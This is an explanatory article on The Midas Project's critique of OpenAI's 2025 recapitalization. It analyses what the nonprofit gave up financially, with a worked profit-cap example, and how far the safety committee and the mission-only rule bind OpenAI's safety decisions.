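# Tyler Johnston and The Midas Project on OpenAI's completed 2025 recapitalization

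## The 2025 restructuring and what The Midas Project asked of it

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, finished turning its business into a company with ordinary shares, while the nonprofit that started it formally stayed in control. The Midas Project, a small watchdog group run by Tyler Johnston, judged that the public had given up "tens or hundreds of billions of dollars" in the restructuring. The group also warned that the main safety duty that survived would be only as strong as OpenAI's definition of "safety and security".

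Both judgments come from a statement by the organisation, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*. Johnston, also quoted in the post, wrote that the nonprofit's valuation was one problem but that the problems "extend pretty far beyond valuations". OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor (2025), gave nearly the opposite account in *Built to benefit everyone*, writing that the nonprofit "remains in control" and had become one of the best-resourced philanthropic organisations ever. The Midas Project replied that the nonprofit might be, financially, one of the worst-performing in history. Taylor was describing what the nonprofit held, while The Midas Project was judging the same shareholding by what the nonprofit had given up.

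OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, and its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Since 2019 a for-profit subsidiary has built and sold its models. The 2025 deal, which OpenAI calls a recapitalization, made that subsidiary a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit. The subsidiary is now called OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit is called the OpenAI Foundation.

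### Johnston and his organisation

Johnston founded The Midas Project in early 2024. On his profile at Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects, he lists earlier jobs at The Humane League, which campaigns against the mistreatment of farm animals, and the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat. On a podcast of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, he discussed using the watchdog tactics of animal-rights groups on AI companies.

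The Midas Project is tiny. At one early point Johnston reported about $50,000 in the bank and in pending grants, enough for roughly a year. The group depends on public donations, and most of its campaigners are unpaid volunteers. It states on its donation page that it accepts no direct corporate contributions from companies in the industries it monitors and no money from their leaders. Much of its work is holding AI companies to their past promises. In another project, it checked whether sixteen technology organisations had kept the safety pledges they made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Its case against OpenAI takes the same approach, so it relies heavily on what OpenAI said in 2019.

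### What OpenAI had promised in 2019

In March 2019 OpenAI set up its for-profit subsidiary to raise money from investors, and put unusual limits on it. A profit cap limited each investor to 100 times the original stake, so someone who put in $10 million could take out no more than $1 billion, and anything above that went to the nonprofit. The nonprofit also had management control of the subsidiary, which gave it much more power than a shareholder's vote would have.

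OpenAI made two further promises about AGI itself. It reserved AGI technology for the nonprofit to govern, and its agreement with Microsoft, its largest outside investor, excluded AGI from the technology Microsoft could use. As Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out, this left open the possibility that OpenAI would never commercialise AGI, if that was best for humanity. (Not For Private Gain is a group of lawyers, former OpenAI staff and others who opposed the restructuring; its views are often milder than The Midas Project's.) In its Charter, a published statement of principles, OpenAI also promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to AGI first, and to start assisting it.

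In a May 2025 letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Not For Private Gain explained that they could hold all of OpenAI to its mission, because attorneys general have authority over the decisions of a charity's board and OpenAI's nonprofit board had full control of the company.

Johnston's argument starts from that legal position. On 18 June 2025, The Midas Project and another watchdog, The Tech Oversight Project, published *The OpenAI Files* (2025), a 50-page report on OpenAI's governance, leadership and safety record that draws on more than 200 sources. In The Tech Oversight Project's press release, *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Johnston said that the nonprofit structure "creates a fiduciary duty to humanity", meaning a legal obligation to act in humanity's interest. He said OpenAI owed this duty to every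 reader of the report, each of whom might now lose "a slice of the future to which we were previously entitled."

The first half of this claim is well supported. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) names "all of humanity" as the nonprofit's beneficiaries and the state's attorney general as their representative. The second half is less exact, because profits above the cap would have gone to the nonprofit to spend on its mission, and no reader of *The OpenAI Files* had a personal claim to a portion. Still, the premise explains why Johnston treats a change in who owns a private company's shares as a loss to the public. If the nonprofit held its rights on humanity's behalf, its directors could not simply give those rights away as if they owned them.

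### The December 2024 plan and the reversal

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI proposed to undo most of the 2019 arrangement. The for-profit would become a PBC with ordinary shares and would "run and control" the business. The nonprofit would hire its own staff and pursue charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. It would hold a minority of the shares and, according to Not For Private Gain, have no more power over the company than any other minority shareholder. The attorneys general would also have lost most of their authority over the company, since they supervise charities and the charity would no longer have controlled it.

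According to *The OpenAI Files*, OpenAI admitted that it was making these changes for investors who had made their funding conditional on them. The Midas Project saw this as an argument against the plan, because the original structure existed to keep investors from having that kind of influence. It could also be read as evidence that the 2019 structure had become very hard to finance. Mowshowitz, one of the deal's harshest critics, grants that the old situation "was not sustainable in practice", but he doubts that OpenAI had to lift the caps on existing investments to raise new money.

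Opposition grew over the following months. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review in October 2024, before the formal proposal, and she coordinated with her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta. Fortune (2025) reported that former OpenAI employees and other charities petitioned both officials to block the plan. On 5 May 2025 OpenAI reversed course, and Taylor announced that the nonprofit would continue to oversee and control the business. Jennings's office later credited the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general.

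The reversal was narrower than it sounded, since OpenAI still planned to create a PBC and remove the profit caps. On the day of the announcement, Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* asked what "control" would mean in practice. A week later, Not For Private Gain argued that the safeguards of the 2019 structure would not exist by default under the revised plan. In June, *The OpenAI Files* similarly argued that the nonprofit was keeping control "in some limited sense" and that the company could still sideline the mission.

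### The seven questions

By the summer, OpenAI had promised control but had not said what that meant. On 4 August 2025, The Midas Project, Not For Private Gain and EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 Californian philanthropic, labour and nonprofit groups, published an open letter asking OpenAI to explain. More than 100 people and organisations signed at the start, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the economist Oliver Hart and nine former OpenAI staff. The number of signatories later passed 10,000.

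The complaint behind the letter was about secrecy. OpenAI, the signatories wrote in a passage that Al-Sibai, in *Top AI Experts Concerned That OpenAI Has Betrayed Humankind*, quotes, was "sitting on both sides of the table in a closed boardroom". The nonprofit was negotiating with its own subsidiary, in other words, and the people it was supposed to represent could not see the terms. Encode (2025), an advocacy group whose general counsel was a lead author of Not For Private Gain, summarised the seven subjects on which the signatories wanted answers:

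1. Would OpenAI keep its legal duty to put the charitable mission ahead of profit? Directors of an ordinary PBC only have to balance the two.
2. Would the nonprofit keep its control of the business, or would the new structure disempower it?
3. Did the nonprofit's directors have financial conflicts of interest, in particular through equity in the new company? These were the people deciding what the nonprofit would accept for its rights.
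4. Would the profit caps stay, and would OpenAI honour its commitment to devote the excess to humanity's benefit?
5. Would OpenAI commercialise AGI, after promising that the nonprofit would govern it? The question was pressing because OpenAI was reportedly renegotiating Microsoft's rights to AGI at the time.
6. Did OpenAI still stand by its Charter, including the promise to stop competing with a safer rival and assist it?
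7. Would OpenAI publish the operating agreement between the nonprofit and the for-profit? This was the legal document behind the arrangement, and without its terms outsiders could not work out what the nonprofit was being asked to trade.

Johnston said in the press release that the organisers were trying to take OpenAI's leaders at their word, and added, "Now it's time for them to show the receipts".

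The questions are useful tests because the group set them twelve weeks before the deal closed, so nobody can say it chose them to suit the result. They were not entirely neutral, though. OpenAI had already made clear in May that the caps would go, so the fourth question was closer to a demand that it reconsider, or at least admit the fact publicly. All seven also use the 2019 promises as the standard. None is about the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, which the attorneys general later relied on heavily. The eventual answer to the first question did not fit the letter's yes-or-no framing, because the mission would come first for safety and security decisions but not necessarily for others.

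### The subpoena

On the evening of 19 August, fifteen days after the letter came out, Johnston was in California when his roommate messaged him that a man was at their door with legal papers. The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came*, which describes Johnston as his organisation's sole employee, reports that OpenAI had hired a process server from an Oklahoma firm to deliver a subpoena. According to The Decoder, OpenAI wanted all of the group's communications with journalists, among others. In a later interview, covered by Landymore in Futurism, Johnston said OpenAI also demanded to know every former employee, congressional office and potential investor the group had spoken to, and what it had said to them. In October 2025, NBC News counted at least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI that had received subpoenas.

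OpenAI's Jason Kwon said the subpoenas were part of the company's defence against Elon Musk, the OpenAI co-founder who was suing it over its departure from its nonprofit origins. He said OpenAI wanted to know whether competitors were backing its critics. Kwon had a specific reason for the Encode subpoena, since Encode had taken Musk's side in the lawsuit. The grounds for subpoenaing The Midas Project look weaker. Two months earlier, *The OpenAI Files* had stated that its makers had received no funding or direction from Musk, his company xAI or any other OpenAI competitor. OpenAI did not have to believe that, and could reasonably have requested funding records to check. But a list of every former employee who had talked to the group would tell OpenAI much more about who was criticising it than about who funded the group.

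### The outcome

The restructuring roughly followed the May announcement. On 11 September, Taylor (2025) said in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* that the nonprofit would have both control and a stake worth more than $100 billion. When the deal closed on 28 October, the Foundation held 26% of the company and Microsoft held about 27% (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*). That left about 47% for employees and other investors. The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to extra shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

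Neither attorney general objected, but both attached conditions. California's are in a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI (California Attorney General, 2025), and Delaware's are in a statement of no objection. Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions in the agreements. For example, the Foundation appoints the company's directors, and on safety and security issues those directors may consider only the mission. Delaware Attorney General Jennings had hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, the investment bank Moelis & Company, to examine the transaction.

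Whether this counts as a success depends largely on which earlier arrangement it is compared with. It is clearly better for the nonprofit than the December 2024 plan, because the nonprofit kept control that OpenAI had planned to take away. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain called the result "a substantial improvement" on that proposal but still held that it went against OpenAI's charitable purpose. Mowshowitz was more critical of the comparison, likening it to talking a mugger down to half your money and then treating the exchange as a gain.

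The Midas Project used 2019 as its baseline, which seems right for judging what the public lost. The caps and the nonprofit's management control were in force until the deal replaced them, whereas the December plan was only ever a proposal. In its September 2026 update, Not For Private Gain (2026) put more weight on the same comparison, calling the restructuring "a major loss for the public", though one in which the nonprofit kept its critical responsibility for safety.

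## What the nonprofit gave up financially

The Midas Project's financial argument compares the nonprofit's old and new claims on OpenAI's business. Until October 2025, the nonprofit had a right to all the profit left after investors received their capped returns. That right could have paid nothing or trillions of dollars. The nonprofit now has 26% of the shares and a warrant. The size of its loss depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns and how much of that investors could have taken first. OpenAI has not published the terms that would determine the investors' share.

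### How the profit caps worked

In 2019 OpenAI said it would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, and that it knew of no existing legal structure that would let it raise the money while serving its mission. It therefore created what it called a "capped-profit" company, which limited what employees and investors could earn.

The limit on returns of 100 times the original stake applied only to first-round investors. OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor, and said from the start that it expected them to be lower. A forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, collects what is publicly known about them. In 2021 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the cap was "single digits now", apparently meaning the cap on new investments.

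The terms then moved in the investors' favour. In 2023 The Information and The Economist reported that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, the cap would double in about four years and grow sixfold in ten. According to the post, OpenAI had neither discussed nor acknowledged the change.

### The Midas Project's argument

The group began by citing OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who wrote when OpenAI introduced the caps that success would mean creating "orders of magnitude more value than any existing company", and that "all but a fraction" would return to the world. In the October 2025 statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, The Midas Project concluded that the nonprofit was "already entitled to the vast majority of the company's cash flows". The nonprofit's 26 per cent stake is far less than that, and the profits it gave up now belong to other shareholders. The group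 gave the warrant little weight because OpenAI had not specified its value and the warrant would pay only after a tenfold rise.

This reasoning has a gap, because Brockman was describing an enormously successful OpenAI and the words "already entitled" leave out that condition. If OpenAI turned out to be merely a good business, investors could have taken all the profit without reaching their caps, and the nonprofit's right to the excess would have been worthless.

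The Midas Project had already objected to the size of the stake in September 2025, when Taylor promised the nonprofit more than $100 billion, or about 20% of a company worth $500 billion. The final figure was higher than that, and well above the $30 billion that the press had reported in January, which Not For Private Gain put at between 9% and 19% of the company. Part of the increase in dollars came from the steep rise in OpenAI's valuation, as Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* points out.

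Johnston has said less about the sums. When Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, remarked that the nonprofit's stake was worth only slightly less than all of Anthropic, a rival AI company, Johnston replied that by OpenAI's own account it should be worth "approximately three Anthropics". That implies a stake of at least $390 billion, more than three quarters of OpenAI's valuation at the time. Shares also carry votes, and Johnston told Inside Philanthropy, a news site about charitable giving, that a smaller stake means less control as well as less money.

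The Midas Project's harshest claim was that OpenAI may be "one of the worst financially performing nonprofits in history". This is hard to defend based on what the nonprofit owns, since it began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended the year with assets of about $167 billion. Even Mowshowitz, who thinks no charity has ever transferred more value to private interests, accepts that its performance looks better when measured from its founding. The claim is defensible only as a judgment of the recapitalization alone, and whether it holds depends on how much the nonprofit's old rights were worth.

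### A worked example

A simplified calculation shows when the old terms would have paid the nonprofit more. Let V be all the profit OpenAI ever distributes, and let C be the total that investors could take before reaching their caps. Under the old terms, the nonprofit receives V − C, or nothing if V is smaller than C. Under the new terms, it receives 0.26V. The old terms therefore pay more when V is greater than C/0.74, or about 1.35 times C. The calculation leaves out tax, the timing of payments, the warrant, future share issues and the ordinary stake of about 2% that the nonprofit reportedly held in 2023.

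In 2024 the financial columnist Matt Levine estimated C at about $272 billion, which puts the break-even point at about $368 billion. OpenAI has raised a lot of money since then, so C might have grown much larger if the caps had stayed. For example, a further $40 billion capped at eight times would add $320 billion to C and raise the break-even point to $800 billion.

| Lifetime profit (V) | Old terms, C = $272bn | Old terms, C = $592bn | New terms, 26% |
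|---|---|---|---|
| $200bn | $0 | $0 | $52bn |
| $300bn | $28bn | $0 | $78bn |
| $500bn | $228bn | $0 | $130bn |
| $1tn | $728bn | $408bn | $260bn |
| $5tn | $4,728bn | $4,408bn | $1,300bn |

The new terms are clearly better for the nonprofit if OpenAI does poorly or moderately well, but the old ones are much better if it does extremely well. The value of the old right therefore depends on the chance of an extreme success, even if that chance is small. Suppose OpenAI has a 90% chance of distributing $200 billion and a 10% chance of distributing $5 trillion. With Levine's C, the nonprofit would get nothing in the first case under the old terms, but its average across both would still be about $473 billion, compared with $177 billion under the new terms. The old terms would have the higher average even if the chance of distributing $5 trillion were only 2%. This is a better argument for The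 Midas Project's conclusion than the claim that the nonprofit already had most of the cash flows.

By contrast, the reported 20% annual rise in the caps would reduce the value of the old nonprofit's claim, perhaps by a lot. If the whole of Levine's $272 billion grew at that rate for ten years, C would reach about $1.7 trillion and the break-even point about $2.3 trillion. An OpenAI that distributed $1 trillion would then have paid the old nonprofit nothing, while the new one would receive $260 billion. This probably overstates the effect, because investors would have collected some of their returns earlier and it is unclear whether the rise covered all of them. Still, which arrangement gives the nonprofit more could depend on a contract term that outsiders have never seen.

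Mowshowitz put the loss at more than $250 billion and thought there was a plausible case for more than $500 billion, though he left the full calculation to others. Under Levine's estimate of the capped claims, C (which Mowshowitz considered too low even in 2024), those losses correspond to lifetime profits of roughly $700 billion and a little over $1 trillion. The Midas Project's looser "tens or hundreds of billions" requires lower profits, since the loss passes $10 billion at a lifetime profit of about $380 billion and $100 billion at about $500 billion. Investors who valued OpenAI at $500 billion must have expected it to distribute more than that eventually, since they discount money that arrives years later. So the group's range looks reasonable, provided the capped claims had not grown far beyond Levine's estimate.

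Obsolete calculated a much higher value for OpenAI, $30.9 trillion if it builds AGI, using assumptions from Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia. Under the caps, Microsoft would have received less than 1% of that. Mowshowitz called the calculation "deeply silly" as a basis for valuing the deal, and he is right that nobody should price a charity's assets this way. But it does show that Microsoft gained most from lifting the caps. In the same scenario, its new stake of about 27% would be worth more than $8 trillion before dilution.

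According to Obsolete, Mowshowitz believes that control of the company alone should have entitled the nonprofit to between 20% and 40% of the shares, not counting the profits above the caps. On that view, the nonprofit's 26% stake included little or nothing for giving up those profits. But the nonprofit kept part of its control, so it could hardly expect to be fully compensated for control.

### Dilution and the warrant

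The Foundation's stake would fall from 26% to 20.8% if new investors bought a fifth of the company through a share issue. This would not necessarily make the Foundation poorer, since the company would have the investors' money to spend. Under the old terms, new investors would also have been paid before the nonprofit. But a comparison that assumes the stake will always be 26% makes the new terms look better for the nonprofit than they are.

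As OpenAI describes the warrant, the Foundation receives extra shares only if the share price rises at least tenfold over 15 years, so a ninefold rise would earn it none. A tenfold rise requires growth of about 16.6% a year. Starting from $500 billion, the company would have to reach at least $5 trillion, and probably more, because issuing new shares increases the value of the whole company without increasing the price of each share. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that such a trigger also rewards speed.

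OpenAI promised "significant additional equity" but gave no number. Obsolete cites a report in The Information that the Foundation could receive shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars if the company reached $5 trillion. With its 26% stake, the Foundation would then hold between $1.5 trillion and $2.2 trillion. The old terms would still have paid more unless investors' capped claims had grown to around $3 trillion, which would take about thirteen years of 20% growth from Levine's figure. The warrant therefore recovers some, but probably not most, of what the nonprofit gave up in the best outcomes.

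Not For Private Gain therefore made its verdict conditional. It said it would be pleased if the shares and warrant together were worth close to the expected value of the old rights, based on the financial projections OpenAI had shown investors. It thought this unlikely, and said that otherwise the deal was a loss for the public. In November 2025 it asked OpenAI to disclose the warrant's economics immediately, and noted that a full assessment would also require the details of the caps.

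### Why OpenAI wanted the caps gone

In May 2025, Altman publicly explained that the capped structure had made sense when "there might be one dominant AGI effort" but no longer did with many strong AGI companies. OpenAI would instead have "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". OpenAI's *Our structure* adds that all shareholders, including the Foundation, now benefit proportionally from any rise in the company's value, which OpenAI presents as aligning their incentives.

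Obsolete answers that the caps limit investors' returns only if OpenAI does very well. If competition really prevents any single company from making extreme profits, the caps cost investors little, and there was no reason to put so much political effort into removing them. This seems mostly right, and it makes Altman's explanation a weak reason for giving up the outcomes that would have paid the nonprofit most. But simplicity has some value of its own, because with a different cap for each investor, OpenAI had no ordinary share that it could easily price, sell or list on a stock exchange.

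OpenAI's more practical defence was about fundraising. It told California's attorney general in a letter that "many potential investors" had declined to join recent rounds because of its nonprofit governance structure. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) explained that tens of billions of dollars in recent funding also depended on a restructuring, and that a public benefit corporation places no limit on what investors can earn. According to a timeline in TIME, half of a $40 billion investment by SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, depended on OpenAI lifting the profit cap and issuing ordinary equity by early 2026. Johnston told TIME that this clause might be there to "artificially put pressure" on the attorneys general to decide quickly.

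He may have been right about the effect, whatever SoftBank intended. A company that agrees to such a condition can later cite it as proof that it has no choice. But SoftBank did approve its remaining $22.5 billion around the time the restructuring closed, and OpenAI was projecting that it would burn through $115 billion by 2029.

Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, argued that a cap of 100 times "does not really constrain" fundraising. He is right about a cap that high, but by 2021 new investors apparently had caps below ten times, which could well deter someone buying into a company already worth hundreds of billions. Mowshowitz makes the better objection that OpenAI could have offered new investors uncapped shares without lifting the caps on earlier investments. He also doubts the threat that earlier investors would demand refunds if their caps stayed, because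 those who bought in at a valuation below $200 billion would hardly want their original money back once the company was worth $500 billion.

If OpenAI had instead sold new investors an uncapped 15% share of its profits and left the existing caps alone, the nonprofit would have received $578 billion in the worked example, using Levine's C and lifetime profits of $1 trillion. That is more than twice what it gets from a 26% stake. Whether OpenAI could have negotiated this is uncertain. Microsoft had the power to block a restructuring, and its approval came with changed partnership terms and a stake worth $135 billion.

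Defenders of the deal can also argue that a small share of an OpenAI that can raise money is worth more than a large share of one that can't. This is a serious argument, but in the example it requires much higher profits. If OpenAI would have distributed $500 billion with the caps in place, the nonprofit would have received $228 billion. For a 26% stake to match that, removing the caps would have to raise total profits to about $877 billion. If the capped company would have made $1 trillion, the uncapped one would need to make $2.8 trillion. But if OpenAI would have run out of money or fallen far behind its rivals under the caps, the nonprofit does much better under the new terms. OpenAI's letter shows that some investors stayed away, but it doesn't show that OpenAI could not have found enough others.

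### Money before AGI

Taylor also argued that the nonprofit "now has a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". The old right to excess profits would have paid only after investors had reached their caps, perhaps decades later. If research on safety or disease can do the most good in the years before AGI, a smaller sum now could help the mission more than a larger one later. A charity might also sensibly prefer a fairly dependable $130 billion to an uncertain chance at trillions. The argument is strongest if the Foundation uses its shares to fund spending during those years.

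The OpenAI Foundation is now extremely rich on paper. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the Foundation's first tax filing since the restructuring, which the newspaper obtained. At the end of 2025 the Foundation held about $140.2 billion in equity and rights to a further $26.8 billion in shares, presumably the warrant. Its estimated assets made it the largest charity in the United States, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation. The Times added that the value had almost certainly increased during 2026 as OpenAI's valuation rose. That increase does not rebut The Midas Project's objection, because a more valuable OpenAI also makes the old right to profits above the caps more valuable.

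Spending has been much slower. When the deal closed, OpenAI committed $25 billion, with no timetable, to curing diseases and to "AI resilience" (preparing society for the problems that AI creates). The nonprofit gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025. In March 2026, Taylor said in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the nonprofit expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year, including early money towards the $25 billion. By early December it had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news article that draws on the Times report.

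That is far more than in 2025 and roughly what Taylor had promised. It is also only about 0.6% of the Foundation's assets at the end of 2025, and at $1 billion a year the full pledge would take 25 years to fulfill. A new foundation needs time to hire people who can judge grants, so one slow year doesn't refute the argument for getting money early. But the nonprofit gave up its claim on later profits partly for the chance to spend sooner, and so far it has made little use of that chance.

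The Foundation's programmes look more independent of OpenAI's business than some critics feared. In May 2025 Obsolete had predicted that the nonprofit would mostly buy OpenAI's services for charities and governments. The announced priorities instead include Alzheimer's research, public health data, biosecurity, children's safety and independent testing of AI models, although another programme will help charities to use AI. Jacob Trefethen, who oversaw more than $500 million in science and health grants at the funder Coefficient Giving, leads the work on disease. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, leads the work on AI resilience. Not For Private Gain had identified AI resilience as the hardest area for the Foundation to run impartially, because good safety research might expose risks in OpenAI's models and so reduce the value of the shares that fund the work.

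## Whether safety decisions still answer to the mission

Before the restructuring, the nonprofit's board could direct any decision at OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary. The board now has direct authority only over safety and security decisions. The Midas Project regarded this authority as a safeguard but warned that OpenAI could weaken it by defining safety very narrowly.

### The mission-only rule and the committee

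The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the company's directors to consider only the mission when deciding "safety and security issues". This is stricter than the usual rule for a PBC, whose directors balance its mission against other interests. The agreement expressly bars them from considering "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest" in these decisions. The company had to put this rule in its certificate of incorporation, the founding document it files publicly in Delaware, and cannot amend that part without the nonprofit's written approval.

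The nonprofit also has a Safety and Security Committee (SSC), made up of its own directors, that oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys models. In November 2025 its four members were Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning who chairs it; Adam D'Angelo, a co-founder of the website Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US general with a background in cybersecurity; and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive. The agreement requires a contract between the nonprofit and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over company actions relating to safety and security. The committee can halt a release or order the company to reduce a risk.

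The committee can halt a release even when it is permitted by the risk thresholds in the Preparedness Framework, the document OpenAI uses to decide when a model is safe to release. For example, the framework would allow the release of a new model if tests showed that its hacking ability was below the level requiring extra safeguards. The committee could still refuse, perhaps because it distrusted the tests or had noticed a danger that the framework does not cover. Mowshowitz particularly welcomed that the committee does not have to give any specific justification.

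### The Midas Project's objection

The agreements never define "safety and security issues". In its October 2025 statement, The Midas Project argued that the whole safeguard depends on how broadly OpenAI interprets that phrase. It said it would not be surprised if OpenAI tried to exclude most business decisions, such as those about pricing, partnerships, deployment timelines and how to divide its computing power. Shareholders' interests would then determine most of the company's strategy, and the mission-only rule would apply only to "an artificially narrow set of decisions they deem easy or costless".

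All four examples can affect safety. A powerful model spreads faster at a low price, a partner may want to use it for something dangerous, and computing power used to train the next model is not available for testing the current one.

Suppose OpenAI plans to release a model on 20 March, after two more weeks of safety testing. A competitor then announces a similar model for 6 March, and OpenAI's executives want to match that date. On a broad reading, moving the date is a safety issue because it cuts the testing short, so the directors are not allowed to consider the customers or revenue OpenAI would lose by waiting, and the company needs the committee's approval.

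On a narrow reading, the date is a commercial matter, so the directors may weigh the lost revenue against the mission and choose 6 March. OpenAI would consider safety only afterwards, when it checks whether the model meets the thresholds on the new date. The committee would be reviewing a shorter set of tests, under pressure from a launch the company had already scheduled.

### How much the agreements settle

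The objection is weakest on deployment timelines. The agreements count everything the committee's members do in that role as a safety and security issue, so once the committee takes up the March release, OpenAI cannot reply that the date is purely a business matter. The committee's remit also expressly includes "model development and deployment", and the power to halt a release in effect lets it control the date.

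But the narrow reading would still change who has to act first. If the date is a safety issue from the start, the company must get approval before moving it. Otherwise the company can go ahead unless the committee notices the change and objects. A committee of part-time directors is much more likely to miss a change in the second case.

The Midas Project has a stronger case on pricing, partnerships and compute allocation, which the California agreement does not mention. Not For Private Gain raised a similar concern in November 2025, that the mission-only rule did not explicitly cover lobbying. In February 2026 OpenAI made a partnership deal with the Pentagon that had fairly obvious implications for safety and security. Seven months later, Not For Private Gain was still asking OpenAI to disclose whether the committee had reviewed the contract.

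The documents that might contain the answers to these questions are not public. The committee's detailed powers come from a written resolution that the nonprofit's board passed on 15 September 2024, and its approval right is in the separate contract with the company. But the California Attorney General has some protection against later changes. OpenAI must send him the contract and any material amendments to it, and the nonprofit must warn him before it materially changes the committee's authority. The approval right must also be "consistent with current practice" as it stood before the restructuring. OpenAI would therefore find it hard to rewrite the committee's powers in secret. It could more easily keep the wording and interpret it more narrowly, because the agreement does not clearly require notice of a new interpretation.

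Even a broad reading leaves room for commercial pressure, since the directors decide what the mission requires. Mowshowitz summarised the rule as forbidding the committee to consider competitive pressures or market timing, but the California agreement contains no such list, only the general ban on other interests. A director in the March example could not argue that OpenAI would lose money by waiting, but could reach the same decision for a permitted reason by arguing that humanity is better off if OpenAI stays ahead of a less careful competitor. This seems a more serious weakness than the definition of safety, because a director could sincerely reason this way without evading the rule.

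The wording of the mission does little to prevent this. The nonprofit's 2020 certificate of incorporation commits it to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and adds only that it "may" support efforts to develop the technology safely. OpenAI has removed safety language from its mission statement, and Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability, argues that it is hard to hold the boards responsible for safety when the mission does not mention it (Fortune, 2026). The restructuring did not change the legal mission, though, because the agreements kept the certificate's wording.

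The Foundation's own finances might also influence the committee. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant's reward for speed could bias release decisions. The mission-only rule should exclude this consideration, because the Foundation is a stockholder. A director might still feel that a richer Foundation could do more for the mission. The incentive is probably small for any single release, since a few weeks' delay would rarely determine whether the share price rises tenfold in 15 years.

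### More favourable readings

Some of the deal's critics thought the safety terms were fairly good. Mowshowitz, who called the financial side a theft, wrote that the terms on control had "real teeth" and were about as good as anyone could hope for once OpenAI became a PBC. He thought they would matter more than the nonprofit's share of the profits if OpenAI respected their spirit, but he doubted that the company would follow the mission-only rule completely.

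Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who co-wrote Not For Private Gain's statements, gave the most direct answer to the narrow-definition objection. In *OpenAI: The nonprofit refuses to die* (2025), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said there was "at least an argument" that the committee decides what falls within its remit. If he is right, the committee could decide that the March release date falls within its remit even if the company's executives called it a business matter.

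The committee would probably at least hear about the date if the company's board did. Kolter can attend that board's meetings and receives all the information its directors regularly receive, and the committee's other three members were already directors of the company. The reading helps much less with decisions that staff make without telling any director.

Whitmer also pointed out that putting the rule in the certificate could help shareholders enforce it. A group holding at least 2% of the shares could sue on the company's behalf if the directors put profit ahead of safety. He knew of no reported case in which shareholders had enforced a PBC's mission this way, but thought OpenAI's unusually clear wording would improve their chances. The shareholders would have to care enough about safety to bring a case that might reduce the value of their shares.

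Johnston mainly doubted whether the committee would use its authority. Its four volunteers might have to block a product worth billions of dollars, and he said that leaving them without staff would be "a big failure mode".

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, defended the deal, saying it "requires primacy for safety and security". According to the Delaware Department of Justice, one of her three aims in the review was to keep the company's financial interests from diluting the safety mission. Her office described the committee as "a critical decision maker" and stressed its power to halt releases that the thresholds would allow. This is a good response to the claim that the nonprofit kept no real power, but it doesn't resolve The Midas Project's objection, because Jennings's announcement doesn't define the phrase "safety and security issues" either.

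Besides relying on the definition, the attorneys general can sue if OpenAI breaks the agreements or if the nonprofit's directors neglect their duty to the mission. Under the California agreement, senior company staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, so an official who thought OpenAI was reading the rule too narrowly could challenge it privately long before going to court. It is not publicly known whether either office has done so.

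### The promise to stop and assist

The agreements also preserved the OpenAI Charter, including its promise to stop competing with a safer rival and help it instead. The company must publish the Charter as the principles it will use to carry out the mission. An attorney in Jennings's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got".

In the March example, a director who argues that OpenAI must win the race for humanity's sake has to account for the Charter, under which losing to a careful competitor can be the right outcome. But the director could reply that technical leadership is also one of the Charter's principles.

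The promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation. The attorneys general required OpenAI to put the mission and the mission-only rule in the certificate, but they accepted less for the Charter: OpenAI had to publish it, with a statement that its principles would guide the company. Not For Private Gain argued that the promise would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate. Whitmer would also have preferred to see it there, though he said even a reference to the Charter was more than he had expected.

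The difference affects how easily OpenAI could abandon the promise. The California agreement requires the nonprofit's approval and 21 days' notice to the attorney general before the company changes the mission in its certificate. It sets no similar requirements for editing the Charter. If OpenAI openly dropped the promise, however, the attorneys general could argue that it had broken the agreement. OpenAI could more easily leave the promise in the Charter and never find that its conditions had been met, since it would presumably judge whether a competitor was close enough to AGI and careful enough about safety.

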